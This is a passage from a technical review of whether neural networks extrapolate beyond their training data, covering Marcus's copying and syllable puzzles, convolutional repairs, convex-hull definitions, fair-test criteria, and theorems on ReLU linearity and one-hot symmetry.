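Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, applied the same test to six other systems. Accuracy on contradictions fell in all six, by 5 to 18 points. Minervini and Riedel, two of Jeff Mitchell's co-authors, had trained one of these systems with a penalty for breaking logical rules, but its accuracy still fell from 75.1% to 64.6%. A penalty during training therefore seems weaker than a constraint in the architecture, although this system and S-DAM differ in other ways too.

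Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to how the dataset was made. Paid workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis that contradicted it, often using words such as "nobody" and "nothing". A system can learn to rely on these words in the hypothesis and make little use of the premise. Swapping the sentences moves the words into the premise, where the system has not learned to use them.

This also makes S-DAM's result less impressive. Because S-DAM adds up both orders of the sentence pair, a shortcut that works when "nobody" is in the hypothesis also works when "nobody" is in the premise. The constraint makes S-DAM consistent, but does not show that S-DAM recognises contradictions by their meaning.

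Earlier training can teach a network logical regularities that nobody built in. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models of the GPT-4 generation accept that a mathematical statement entails itself, and found 3 errors in 2,312 pairs. These models learned the rule almost completely from huge amounts of text, whereas S-DAM's designers could guarantee its own rule before training began.

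### Analogies between words

Jeff Mitchell and colleagues' third experiment removes a global structure instead of adding one. The program word2vec uses a large amount of text to give each word a vector, a list of numbers that helps predict which words appear near each other. Arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies. If you take the vector for "queen", subtract "woman" and add "man", the result is close to "king". This works because the step from "woman" to "man" is roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king".

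Jeff Mitchell and colleagues suspected that this regularity depends on the linear way in which word2vec scores a word against its context. If $t$ is the vector of the target word and $c$ is the vector of the context, the score depends on the product $t\cdot c$. Adding a step $d$ to the context changes the product by

$$t\cdot(c+d) - t\cdot c = t\cdot d$$

The change does not depend on $c$, so the same step has the same effect everywhere in the space. To break this regularity, they passed each number in the context vector through a function whose graph is a line with a kink. The effect of a step then depends on which side of the kink it starts from. They trained both versions on 17 million words of Wikipedia and tested them on a standard set of analogies.

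| Version | 100 numbers per vector | 200 numbers per vector | 400 numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.38% | 53.18% | 50.77% |
| Non-linear | 42.96% | 40.66% | 32.43% |

The non-linear version did worse at every size, and the gap widened from 7 points to 18. The non-linear version has twice as many parameters per word, but that does not explain the result, because the linear version with 400 numbers is about as large as the non-linear version with 200 and scored ten points higher.

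The test may favour the linear version, because it finds each answer by adding and subtracting vectors. A non-linear model could contain the same relations between words in a form that this arithmetic does not reveal. So the experiment shows that linear scoring helps with linear analogies, but it does not establish the general claim about global structure. It also does not test learning from few examples, since both versions needed millions of words.

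### How local a model is

Statisticians have a way to measure the difference between local and global models. Many methods of curve fitting predict a value by adding up the training outputs $Y_i$, each with its own weight:

$$\hat g(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(s,t_i)\,Y_i$$

Here $s$ is the input for which a prediction is needed, $t_i$ are the training inputs, and $G(s,t_i)$, the equivalent kernel, measures how much the example at $t_i$ affects the prediction at $s$. Silverman (1984), in *Spline Smoothing*, worked out this kernel for smoothing splines, which are flexible curves fitted with a penalty for bending. Away from the ends of the data, an example's influence is strongest nearby and falls rapidly with distance. It also covers a narrower region where examples are dense, which Silverman considered an advantage.

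The points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) illustrate what this means for extrapolation. The table shows how much each point contributes to the prediction for an input of 10, first for a fitted straight line and then for a local average whose weights fall off quickly with distance.

| Method | Share of 1 | Share of 2 | Share of 3 | Share of 4 | Prediction at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
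| Local average | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | about 4 |

The line uses all four points, even the most distant, and continues the trend, while the local average repeats the value of the nearest point.

People who fit curves usually prefer local methods, because an odd value in one place then does not distort the whole curve. But Jeff Mitchell and colleagues point out that scientific laws such as $E = mc^2$ have a global form and often hold far beyond the measurements that led to them. Assuming a global form is still risky, since the wiggly fourth-degree curve described earlier also passes through these four points but predicts 312.4 for an input of 10. Mitchell and colleagues used the equivalent kernel to explain their idea but did not calculate it for their networks, so they did not show by measurement that the networks with more distant influence extrapolated better.

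### New words without shared features

Three years later, Jeff Mitchell and Bowers (2021) returned to both of Marcus's classic tasks in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*. Marcus and several of his opponents had agreed that a network can handle a new input only if that input shares features with the training inputs somewhere in the network. Jeff Mitchell and Bowers argued that a symmetry can link two inputs that share no features.

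They repeated the copying experiment with sixteen even numbers, a single layer of weights and 100 random starts. This time they counted an answer as right only if all five digits were right. The fully connected network copied 12% of the odd numbers and the convolutional network copied 100%. The 12% probably comes from runs in which the untrained weight on the last digit happened to start high enough.

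They also describe a version of the puzzle that people would find hard, in which each position has its own pair of arbitrary symbols and the output is in a different order, so that "!h*7@" becomes "8j?:y". Nobody could guess what to do with a symbol absent from the examples. For a fully connected network, every version of the puzzle is like this because, unlike a convolutional network, it has no built-in information that the fourth input corresponds to the fourth output or that a 1 in one position is the same digit as a 1 in another.

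The syllable task needed a different design. Its training set had 32 labeled three-syllable sequences, half with the pattern ABA and half with ABB. The test set had four sequences made from new syllables. All the syllables were one-hot encoded.

Jeff Mitchell and Bowers arranged each sequence as a grid with twelve rows, one for each syllable in the vocabulary, and three columns, one for each place in the sequence. These are the rows that are not empty:

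| Sequence | Row for "wo" | Row for "fe" |
|---|---|---|
| wo fe wo (ABA) | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| wo fe fe (ABB) | 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 |

The network applies the same weights to every row, treating syllables as convolution normally treats positions in an image. It has two filters, each with three weights. An ABA filter could have the weights 1, −1 and 1, which give a score of 2 for the row 1 0 1 and at most 1 for any row of an ABB sequence. An ABB filter could have −1, 1 and 1, which give 2 for the row 0 1 1 and at most 1 for any row of an ABA sequence. A pooling step keeps each filter's highest score across all twelve rows, but not which row it came from. The filter with the higher score determines the answer.

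The filters have six weights in total, whereas the fully connected version has 864 in its first layer. Training the shared version on "ga ti ga" adjusts the same weights it will later use for "wo". The shared version classified all the new sequences correctly, while the fully connected version got 45% right, which is about chance.

Four test sequences are enough in this design, although they would normally be very little evidence. The network performs exactly the same calculation for "wo fe wo" as for "ga ti ga", so once it has learned one it must get the other right.

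The network has two weaknesses as a model of infants. It learned from labelled examples of both patterns, while the infants in Marcus's study heard one pattern and no labels. Much of its success also depends on the grid, which puts both occurrences of a syllable in the same row, where a filter can compare them directly. Jeff Mitchell and Bowers present the networks as proof that generalisation without shared features is possible. They do not claim that brains use convolution in this form.

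### Who supplied the symmetry

In these successful designs, a person studied the task and built its structure into the network, so training had to set only a handful of weights. The symmetry was a move from one position to another for the digits and the replacement of one word by another for the syllables, and the network designed for the digits was no use for the syllables. The right symmetry is clearly enough for extrapolation from few examples, but these experiments do not test whether a network can discover it.

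Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, did test this. They made eight rotated copies of each image in MNIST, a collection of tens of thousands of handwritten digits. Their networks saw nine of the ten digits at all eight angles, and the remaining digit at every angle except upright. A network that had learned from the nine digits that rotation does not change a digit's identity should have recognised the tenth when it was upright. The researchers tried a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, and withheld the upright images of each digit in turn. All three networks did much worse on the withheld images than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

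Accuracy improved when the images covered more angles, but Perin and Deny attribute this to local fit, because with small enough rotations each missing image has near neighbours in the training set. They found no sudden jump in accuracy that would suggest a network had learned the symmetry. When they shifted digits sideways instead of rotating them, a convolutional network whose design fully ignores position made no errors on the missing images. These results concern standard training on one kind of data, and Perin and Deny do not rule out that networks could learn symmetries with other training methods.

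This fits Marcus's position, since he has never objected to innate structure. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) lists ten things that an intelligent machine might need from the start. One of them is translational invariance, the ability to recognise something wherever it appears, which convolution is meant to provide. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, said in a 2017 debate with Marcus that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus replied by quoting LeCun's 1989 work, in which LeCun assumed that good generalisation requires built-in knowledge of the task. On this reading, Jeff Mitchell's repairs are examples of the innate structure Marcus was asking for.

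But "operations over variables" is a separate item on the same list, and Marcus had argued that people need such operations to solve tasks like these two. The convolutional networks solve both without explicit variables. They learn by ordinary back-propagation, and their basic design dates from 1980, eighteen years before Marcus published the puzzle. If shared weights are enough, success at copying or ABA patterns is not evidence that a mind contains symbols.

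Marcus could answer that shared weights are just a way of building a symbolic rule, as he did in 1998 about a network that slides along the number. Jeff Mitchell and Bowers come close to agreeing. They describe rules and weight sharing as two ways to ensure that replacing one word with another makes no difference. A rule states the pattern once with a variable, and a convolutional network applies a copy of the pattern to every word. But the rule is more general, because a programmer's copy instruction works on whatever the variable holds, while the syllable network works only on words that have a row in its grid.

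The repairs refute the claim that neural networks cannot extrapolate, but they support the 1998 argument about training independence, because CONV and the syllable network succeed by removing that independence. Jeff Mitchell and Bowers say that Marcus correctly identified the limiting factor. The remaining disagreement is about where the structure should come from. Jeff Mitchell and colleagues accept existing background knowledge as one source, citing Marcus, but they also want researchers to uncover new global relations in language, as Kepler and Newton did for the planets.

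## What counts as extrapolation, and when a test is fair

Jeff Mitchell and colleagues accepted Marcus's distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. Other researchers have questioned it. Some argue that networks extrapolate all the time, some that no method ever does, and some that a learner with enough data hardly needs to. It is also unclear whether a network that answers 11110 when given 11111 has made a mistake.

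### Inside and outside the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation if the new point lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull contains every point that is a weighted average of training points, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1:

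$$\text{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

For numbers on a line, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

A point lies outside the hull if it goes further than every training example in at least one direction. A space with hundreds of dimensions has so many directions that a new point almost always goes furthest in at least one. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. If there are fewer than $2^{d/2}/d$ training points, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull shrinks to zero as $d$ grows. As a rough guide, that threshold is 51 points for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions,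 one for each pixel.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used the same definition a year earlier and explained this by the geometry of high dimensions, where most of the volume lies near the boundary. The outermost 1% of the radius accounts for 2% of a disc's area but 63% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume.

Real images behave similarly, even after a trained network has processed them. Balestriero and colleagues used a version of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that turns each image into 512 numbers, pretrained on the ImageNet collection. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

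| Images | Training images | Inside the hull, 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify such images very well, so under this definition the slogan "networks only interpolate" is false.

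Marcus's complaint still holds, as the copying puzzle shows. The 32 five-digit binary numbers are the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and no corner is an average of other corners, so any number left out of training lies outside the convex hull, whether it is even or odd. If the plain network trains on fifteen of the sixteen even numbers, it will copy the sixteenth correctly but fail on the odd ones. The hull definition counts all of these as extrapolation, whereas Marcus's training space separates the sixteenth even number from the odd ones. He could restate his complaint without the word "extrapolation" by saying that plain networks fail when an input changes in a way that it never changed in training. Balestriero and colleagues do not deny this. They conclude that the hull is a poor guide to performance and hope for better geometric definitions.

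In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argues that earlier work looked for the convex hull of the training data in the wrong space. On a bent wire, a point can lie between two others along the wire but not on the straight line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each contain tens of thousands of images, and examined the 128 units of the last hidden layer. A second network compressed the activity of these units into a few numbers and then reconstructed it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy, and in these low-dimensional spaces the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull.

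Compression can create a false impression of interpolation. When Balestriero and colleagues used eight common methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, many corners seemed to lie among the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's result is less open to this objection, because the compressed version kept the information the network needed to classify images. But the result depends on how the images are compressed. In *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) found that test images lay outside the hull in a learned space of 64 dimensions.

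Bonnasse-Gahot also found that a test image's closeness to training images predicted accuracy better than whether it lay inside or outside the hull. This supports Marcus's picture of ordinary image recognition, in which networks do well near their examples. But closeness does not explain the copying puzzle. Every odd number differs from some even training number in just one digit, and a left-out even number is no closer to the training examples, yet the network gets the even number right.

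### Representations that make new cases look familiar

Thomas Dietterich answered Marcus on Twitter in January 2018. According to Mitchell and colleagues, he argued that no method extrapolates. When a method seems to carry what it learned from one kind of case over to another, he held, it is really interpolating, because it represents the two kinds of case in a way that makes them look alike. Synced's *Gary Marcus Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) also quotes him as saying that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings".

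The problem with this reply is that a suitable representation always exists. If we represented each input by its correct output, every task would reduce to copying a familiar kind of value, so we could call any success interpolation after the fact. The important question is how a learner finds such a representation without already knowing the answers. In the copying puzzle, Jeff Mitchell and colleagues supplied the representation by hand when they turned the five digits into a single number.

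*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) presents a general way to find one, which is to rewrite a new input as a training point plus a difference. If the training inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the new input is 7, a learner can treat 7 as 4 plus a step of 3. The training data contain both the point 4 and a step of 3 (from 1 to 4), so only the combination is new. The method needs assumptions about how steps change the answer, which hold for a straight line because a given step has the same effect everywhere. It would not solve the five-digit copying puzzle, because going from 00010 to 00011 changes the last digit and no step between two even numbers does that.

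Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, added a step that rescales each object's features relative to the other objects in the same problem. Sizes of 1, 2 and 3 then look the same as sizes of 101, 102 and 103. On visual analogy problems, networks with this step extrapolated considerably better than networks that used several competing techniques instead. The networks learned the task from data, but the researchers had decided in advance that relative size matters more than absolute size.

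After Dietterich's reply, the dispute is therefore about where the representation comes from. Hidden layers learn useful representations, as he said, but they learn them from the training examples. Anything those examples leave out, such as a 1 in the last digit, has to come from the design or earlier training.

### Fitting the world directly

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains and networks often don't need to extrapolate. A scientist who has measured only a narrow range of cases needs the underlying rule to predict cases outside it. But a learner with millions of adjustable weights and a dense sample of the world can fit what it encounters, because most later cases will fall among earlier ones. Hasson and colleagues call the region covered by those earlier cases the interpolation zone, and this way of learning direct fit.

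One of Hasson and colleagues' main examples is FaceNet, a convolutional network with 140 million weights. It learned from 200 million photographs of 8 million people and could then recognise people who were not in any of them. It scored 95–99% on common tests. They attribute this to the variety of the photographs. They write that the network would have more trouble with East Asian faces if the training set had none, just as many people have more trouble with faces of other races.

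*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, a later paper on vision, also favours direct fit. It concludes from simulations that gradually adapting to the stream of changing views in a newborn's environment, without learning simple rules, is a viable way to learn to see.

But even 200 million photographs are sparse in a space with many dimensions. FaceNet describes each face with 128 numbers. If each number could only be high or low, there would be $2^{128}$ combinations, about 3 followed by 38 zeros. The photographs are enough to cover every combination of only 27 such numbers. So either real faces occupy a tiny part of this space, or the network relies on regularities that hold well beyond neighbouring examples. Hasson and colleagues say that a smooth, low-dimensional structure in the world may make learning easier, but they also suggest that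 real faces vary along more than 100 dimensions.

In their direct-fit account, Hasson and colleagues largely accept Marcus's point about learning from few examples. They illustrate it with points from a parabola. When the points cover only a narrow range, a highly flexible model learns the quirks of the sample and fails outside that range. A model with only the parabola's three coefficients can extrapolate, as long as the data outside the range follow the same parabola. They likewise expect that FaceNet, if trained on just 20 people, would recognise new photographs only within the narrow range of faces those people provide.

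As in the copying puzzle, more data would help only if it widened the range of training examples. Hasson and colleagues could reply that features rarely stay constant in real life the way one does in the puzzle.

### When a failure counts against the learner

A network that outputs 11110 may just have learned a different rule from the one people prefer, since both rules fit the examples. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) propose a condition that a test should meet before a failure counts against the learner.

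Their definition covers tasks that break down into a tree of steps, where each step takes the results of the steps below it as input. A training set is fair if it includes, for each step, every combination of inputs that the step can receive. A simple baseline learner can then solve the whole task. During training, this learner is given the tree and the result of each step, and it stores the results in one table per step. It handles a new case by looking up the result of each step in turn.

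Their worked example uses sentences of logic, where T means true and F means false. "Not" reverses a value, and "same" leaves it unchanged. The arrow in A ⇒ B gives F only when A is T and B is F. These four sentences form a fair training set:

| Training sentence | Value to the right of the arrow | Value of the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ same F | F | F |
| T ⇒ not F | T | T |
| F ⇒ not T | F | T |
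| F ⇒ same T | T | T |

The test sentences are T ⇒ not T, T ⇒ same T, F ⇒ not F and F ⇒ same F. None of them appears in training, but training applies "not" and "same" to both values and the arrow to all four pairs of values. For T ⇒ not T, the baseline looks up "not T" and gets F, then looks up T ⇒ F and gets F. Without the first training sentence, the baseline would have no entry for T ⇒ F, and the test would be unfair.

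Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger test in an artificial language with sentences such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". As in Jeff Mitchell and colleagues' task, a model had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The task allows more than $10^{26}$ sentence pairs, and each model trained on 500,000 of them, with labels for the matching phrases inside each pair as well as for the whole pair. The models had no earlier training. Because the three labels were equally common, guessing would score 33%.

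| Model | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| Tree network, each sentence separately | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Recurrent network | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Tree network, both sentences together | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| The same, with a more flexible function for combining phrases | 99.9% | 90.3% |

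The first four models were standard for this kind of task in 2019, and all failed. Doubling the length of their word vectors made almost no difference. Geiger and colleagues built the last two for the task, to compare the sentences phrase by phrase along the correct tree. Even these fell short of the baseline, which solves the task perfectly.

The experiment makes it hard to attribute failure to missing data, but it does not show that only one rule fit the data. The baseline gets the tree from its designer, while the four standard models did not have the full tree for the pair. A model without the full tree can fit the training pairs with some other rule, and a general theorem about learning shows that the data alone cannot prove that rule wrong. The experiment included no transformers or pretrained models, so it provides little evidence about today's language models.

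Whether the even-odd task is fair depends on how one divides it into steps. Suppose copying consists of five steps, one for each digit. The fifth step never receives a 1 in training, so the task is unfair, but adding a single odd number makes it fair. Even 00000 and 11111 alone would then be a fair training set, because each step receives both a 0 and a 1. But the plain network would still fail after training on them. If all its weights start at 0, training on these two examples moves every weight to 0.2, because only the sum of the five weights leading to each output matters. Given 00001, the network would output 0.2 in all five positions.

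People seem to treat copying as one step repeated at every position. When all the training numbers are even, that step has still received both 0s and 1s, so the original puzzle is fair for people. Geiger and colleagues' definition does not let positions share a step, because it gives each place in the tree its own table. Marcus's test is fair only if one assumes that all positions work alike, and the plain network has no such assumption built in. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that it learns badly from its examples, and better evidence for Marcus's 1998 argument that such a network has a different inductive bias from people and is a poor model of how they generalise.

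### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls the dispute over extrapolation a "proxy battle" over whether networks understand anything. Freeborn thinks both sides of the convex-hull dispute are probably right, because most predictions lie outside the convex hull of the training data but are also close to interpolation on the lower-dimensional surface where natural data tend to lie. Freeborn expects networks to do poorly beyond that surface.

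In Freeborn's account, a system understands some property of the world if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities instead of just memorising cases, and can use that model to make reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep networks often have some understanding, but that it is usually a patchwork of rules that each work in a limited area, with few principles that apply everywhere.

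Freeborn notes that evidence for one part of a unified theory also supports the other parts, whereas the parts of a patchwork give one another little support. This distinction is close to Jeff Mitchell's contrast between local fit and global structure.

Freeborn gives three reasons why patchworks are common. Flexible networks can represent them. Gradient training works by small improvements, so it may find several local solutions before it finds a general one. And once the loss is low, training has little pressure to replace a patchwork that works. The last two reasons suggest that the training method matters as well as the architecture, and that pressure towards simpler solutions could make patchworks less common.

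Freeborn also tested what built-in structure adds, using a small set of Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars, including 12 positions in the sky. One version of the system fitted curves of position against date. It reproduced the observations and interpolated between them, but did not yield the shape of the orbit. The other version had an elliptical orbit and Kepler's law of how a planet's speed changes along it built in, so training only had to set a few numbers. It gave an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093.

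About a dozen observations were enough because the designer had supplied the form of the answer. Freeborn acknowledges that this system did not discover the ellipse, but points out that Kepler did not search all possible curves either.

The hypothesis is hard to test because Freeborn allows that some networks find general rules but does not say how often to expect this. Freeborn also leaves large language models for separate treatment. The hypothesis does not sharply distinguish networks from people either, since Freeborn thinks that much human understanding is also fragmentary. For example, a physicist who easily catches a ball on Earth would probably miss it on the Moon.

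## What has been proved about networks on unseen inputs

Freeborn's hypothesis is about what networks usually do, which makes it hard to refute. Several theorems are more definite about what a network will do outside the region its training examples cover, but they rely on assumptions such as an infinitely wide network or a training set that contains every possible input from that region. They also help distinguish failures that more examples of the same kind could fix from failures that would remain.

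### Functions that agree on the training range

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on the sine function between −π and π. On that range, a polynomial of degree 9 is almost the same function:

$$p(x) = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Outside it, the two separate quickly.

| $x$ | $\sin x$ | $p(x)$ |
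|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

The network had five hidden layers of 256 units and was trained from scratch on 128 noise-free points. One copy received the number $x$ as its input, and another received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, which the researchers call Fourier inputs. The table gives each copy's average error as a share of the average size of the right answers.

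| Input | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The Fourier inputs repeat every 2π. They are 0 and −1 at both π and 3π, for example, so the second network never receives an unfamiliar input. One of its two inputs is also the right answer, which makes the task even easier than it was for Jeff Mitchell's PROJ network. The designer assumed that the function repeats, which happens to be true. If $p$ had been the true function, the second network's error outside the training range would have been 99.8%.

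Testing on data from the training range cannot establish that the assumption is right. For example, a function that equals $\sin x$ up to π and then rises in a straight line agrees with the sine at every point where there are data. Both functions therefore get the same score on held-out examples from that range, however many there are.

The sine and $p$ differ slightly even inside the range, so perfect measurements could tell them apart. Aguilar and colleagues proved how hard this becomes when the measurements are noisy. Suppose that the data come from one of two known functions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between them inside the range, $n$ the number of examples and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. Any method of choosing between the functions has, for at least one of them, a chance of being right of at most

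$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, the same as guessing by coin toss. Each function predicts a list of $n$ values, and the two lists are about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ apart. The best possible method picks the list nearer to the observed data, and it fails when noise moves the data more than halfway from the true list to the wrong one.

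For the sine and $p$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0016. With 128 examples and noise of 0.1, the limit is 54%, and it reaches 95% only at about 42,000 examples. The limit covers methods such as cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

The network failed in the experiment because of its inductive bias. Outside the training range, its output was a smooth curve that gradually levelled off, which matches neither the sine nor $p$. The limit does not explain this failure, because the experiment had no noise.

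In a further test, the researchers chose among four ways of fitting a sine from 200 slightly noisy points between −π and 0. Cross-validation picked the Fourier inputs in 81.3% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. When they instead scored each candidate on 100 new points between 0 and π, a range as wide as the original, they picked the Fourier inputs every time. When the new points came from a strip only about 1% as wide, they picked the Fourier inputs at most 72% of the time, less often than with cross-validation. Data from outside the training range help, as a single odd number does in the copying puzzle, but only if they come from far enough outside it.

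This obstacle differs from the one in David Wolpert's better-known "no free lunch" theorem. Under that theorem, all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs. The theorem no longer applies once we assume that the true function is smooth. The sine and $p$ are both smooth, so assuming smoothness does not help to choose between them.

Earlier training can supply the missing assumption. Aguilar and colleagues gave 128 points of the sine to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other time series. It continued the curve with an error of 8.9%, although they had not specified that the curve repeats. When they gave it 128 points of $p$, it again forecast something close to a sine, with an error of 99.8%. Pretraining had given it a bias toward repeating patterns, which helped it forecast the sine but made its forecast of $p$ worse.

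Suitable inputs are not always enough for a network to extrapolate. The researchers also used data on 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the planet's distance from its star and the star's mass.

| Inputs | Method | Error on the more distant planets |
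|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Network | 79.0% |
| Their logarithms | Network | 60.9% |
| Their logarithms | Linear fit | 3.8% |

The network received inputs that made the law linear, but it still failed to extrapolate the law. Its hidden units used an activation function that levels off for large values.

### Linear behaviour far from the data

Many modern networks use a hidden unit that does not level off. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that networks of such units become linear away from the data. Start at the origin and move in any direction $v$. At a far-off point $x_0$ on this path, a further step of length $h$ changes the output $f$ by an amount that approaches a fixed multiple of $h$:

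$$f(x_0 + hv) - f(x_0) \;\to\; \beta_v\,h$$

The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The remaining deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin.

A small example shows why. With $r(z) = \max(0, z)$, the function

$$f(x) = r(x) + 2\,r(x-1) + 2\,r(x-2)$$

gives 0, 1, 4 and 9 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it fits $x^2$ at all four points. Each term adds one kink, and the last kink is at 2. From there on the function is a straight line with a slope of 5. At 10 it gives 44, where $x^2$ gives 100.

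Moving away from the training data in any fixed direction, the output of a network with finitely many ReLUs eventually follows a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved how quickly the output approaches that line for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the layer is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small. In experiments with ordinary networks of several depths and widths, they found that a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training data. The networks failed to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines.

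Neural networks can extrapolate linear functions, sometimes from very few examples. One theorem proves that $2d$ examples are enough for a linear function of $d$ input variables if they consist of $d$ mutually perpendicular input vectors and their negatives. With five variables, that means ten examples. The negatives are necessary because a ReLU network can have a different slope on each side of the origin. This theorem requires carefully chosen examples, but a second covers randomly drawn ones. If they come from a region that extends in every direction from the origin, the network approaches the right linear function as the number of examples grows.

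Copying a digit is a linear function too, but the even numbers do not meet this condition because their last digit never varies. Xu and colleagues tested such a case by holding one input constant during training, and the networks made much larger errors outside the training data.

To extrapolate something other than a linear function, the designer can build the non-linear part of the task into the network. Xu and colleagues studied graph networks, which run the same small network at every node of a graph, such as a road map, and combine the results from neighbouring nodes. A standard procedure for finding the shortest route from a starting point repeats the following step:

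$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\bigl[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\bigr]$$

Here $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road from its neighbour $v$. A typical graph network adds up the results from the neighbours, so the small network has to learn to find the minimum, which is not linear. If the designer replaces the sum with a minimum, the small network only has to learn addition. In the experiments, this version extrapolated to larger graphs and unfamiliar road lengths much better than the typical one.

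The researchers proved this for a simpler task, finding the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has. Their theorem covers a one-layer, infinitely wide graph network that ends by taking a maximum, and it requires varied training graphs. If all the graphs are rings, every node has two connections, so the network cannot learn how the answer depends on that number.

The non-linear part can also go into the inputs. One task was to predict how bodies move under gravity from their masses, positions and velocities, and the network did badly at unfamiliar masses and distances. The researchers then computed a new input for each pair of bodies:

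$$m_v\,\frac{x_v - x_u}{\lVert x_v - x_u\rVert^3}$$

Apart from a constant, this is Newton's law for the pull of body $v$ on body $u$. The network now extrapolated better, but the designers had supplied the law themselves, so the network only had to add up these pulls and scale them.

### When two unseen words must get the same answer

*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) starts with a puzzle about two-letter words. AA, GG, LL and MM are good, while AG, GL, LM and MA are bad. Given these examples, most people would accept YY and reject YZ. The paper proves that a large class of networks cannot make this distinction when the letters are one-hot encoded.

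Let $L(D, w)$ be the rating that a learner gives to the word $w$ after training on the data $D$, and let $\tau$ be a change to words. The theorem has two conditions:

1. If the same change is made to the training data and the test word, the rating stays the same: $L(\tau(D), \tau(w)) = L(D, w)$.
2. The change leaves the training data as they were: $\tau(D) = D$.

The proof is one line:

$$L(D, \tau(w)) = L(\tau(D), \tau(w)) = L(D, w)$$

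The learner therefore gives $w$ and $\tau(w)$ the same rating. For the puzzle, let $\tau$ swap Y and Z in second place only, so that it turns YY into YZ. No training word contains Y or Z, so the second condition holds.

The first condition depends on the encoding. With one-hot encoding, the second letter has 26 input units, one for each letter, and $\tau$ swaps two of them. Both units start with random weights from the same distribution, and gradient training updates them by the same rule, so it makes no difference which one stands for Y. In a single run the network may rate YY above YZ, but the opposite is equally likely.

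Marcus reached a similar conclusion about "blicket" by working through the equations for particular networks. The theorem holds for any number of layers and training words, as long as Y and Z don't appear in the training words. It also covers every encoding in which the swap is a rotation or reflection of the input.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues checked this with networks that had one to three hidden layers and no earlier training. The 72 training words were the 24 matching pairs from AA to XX and 48 random mismatched pairs. The researchers repeated each experiment 40 times.

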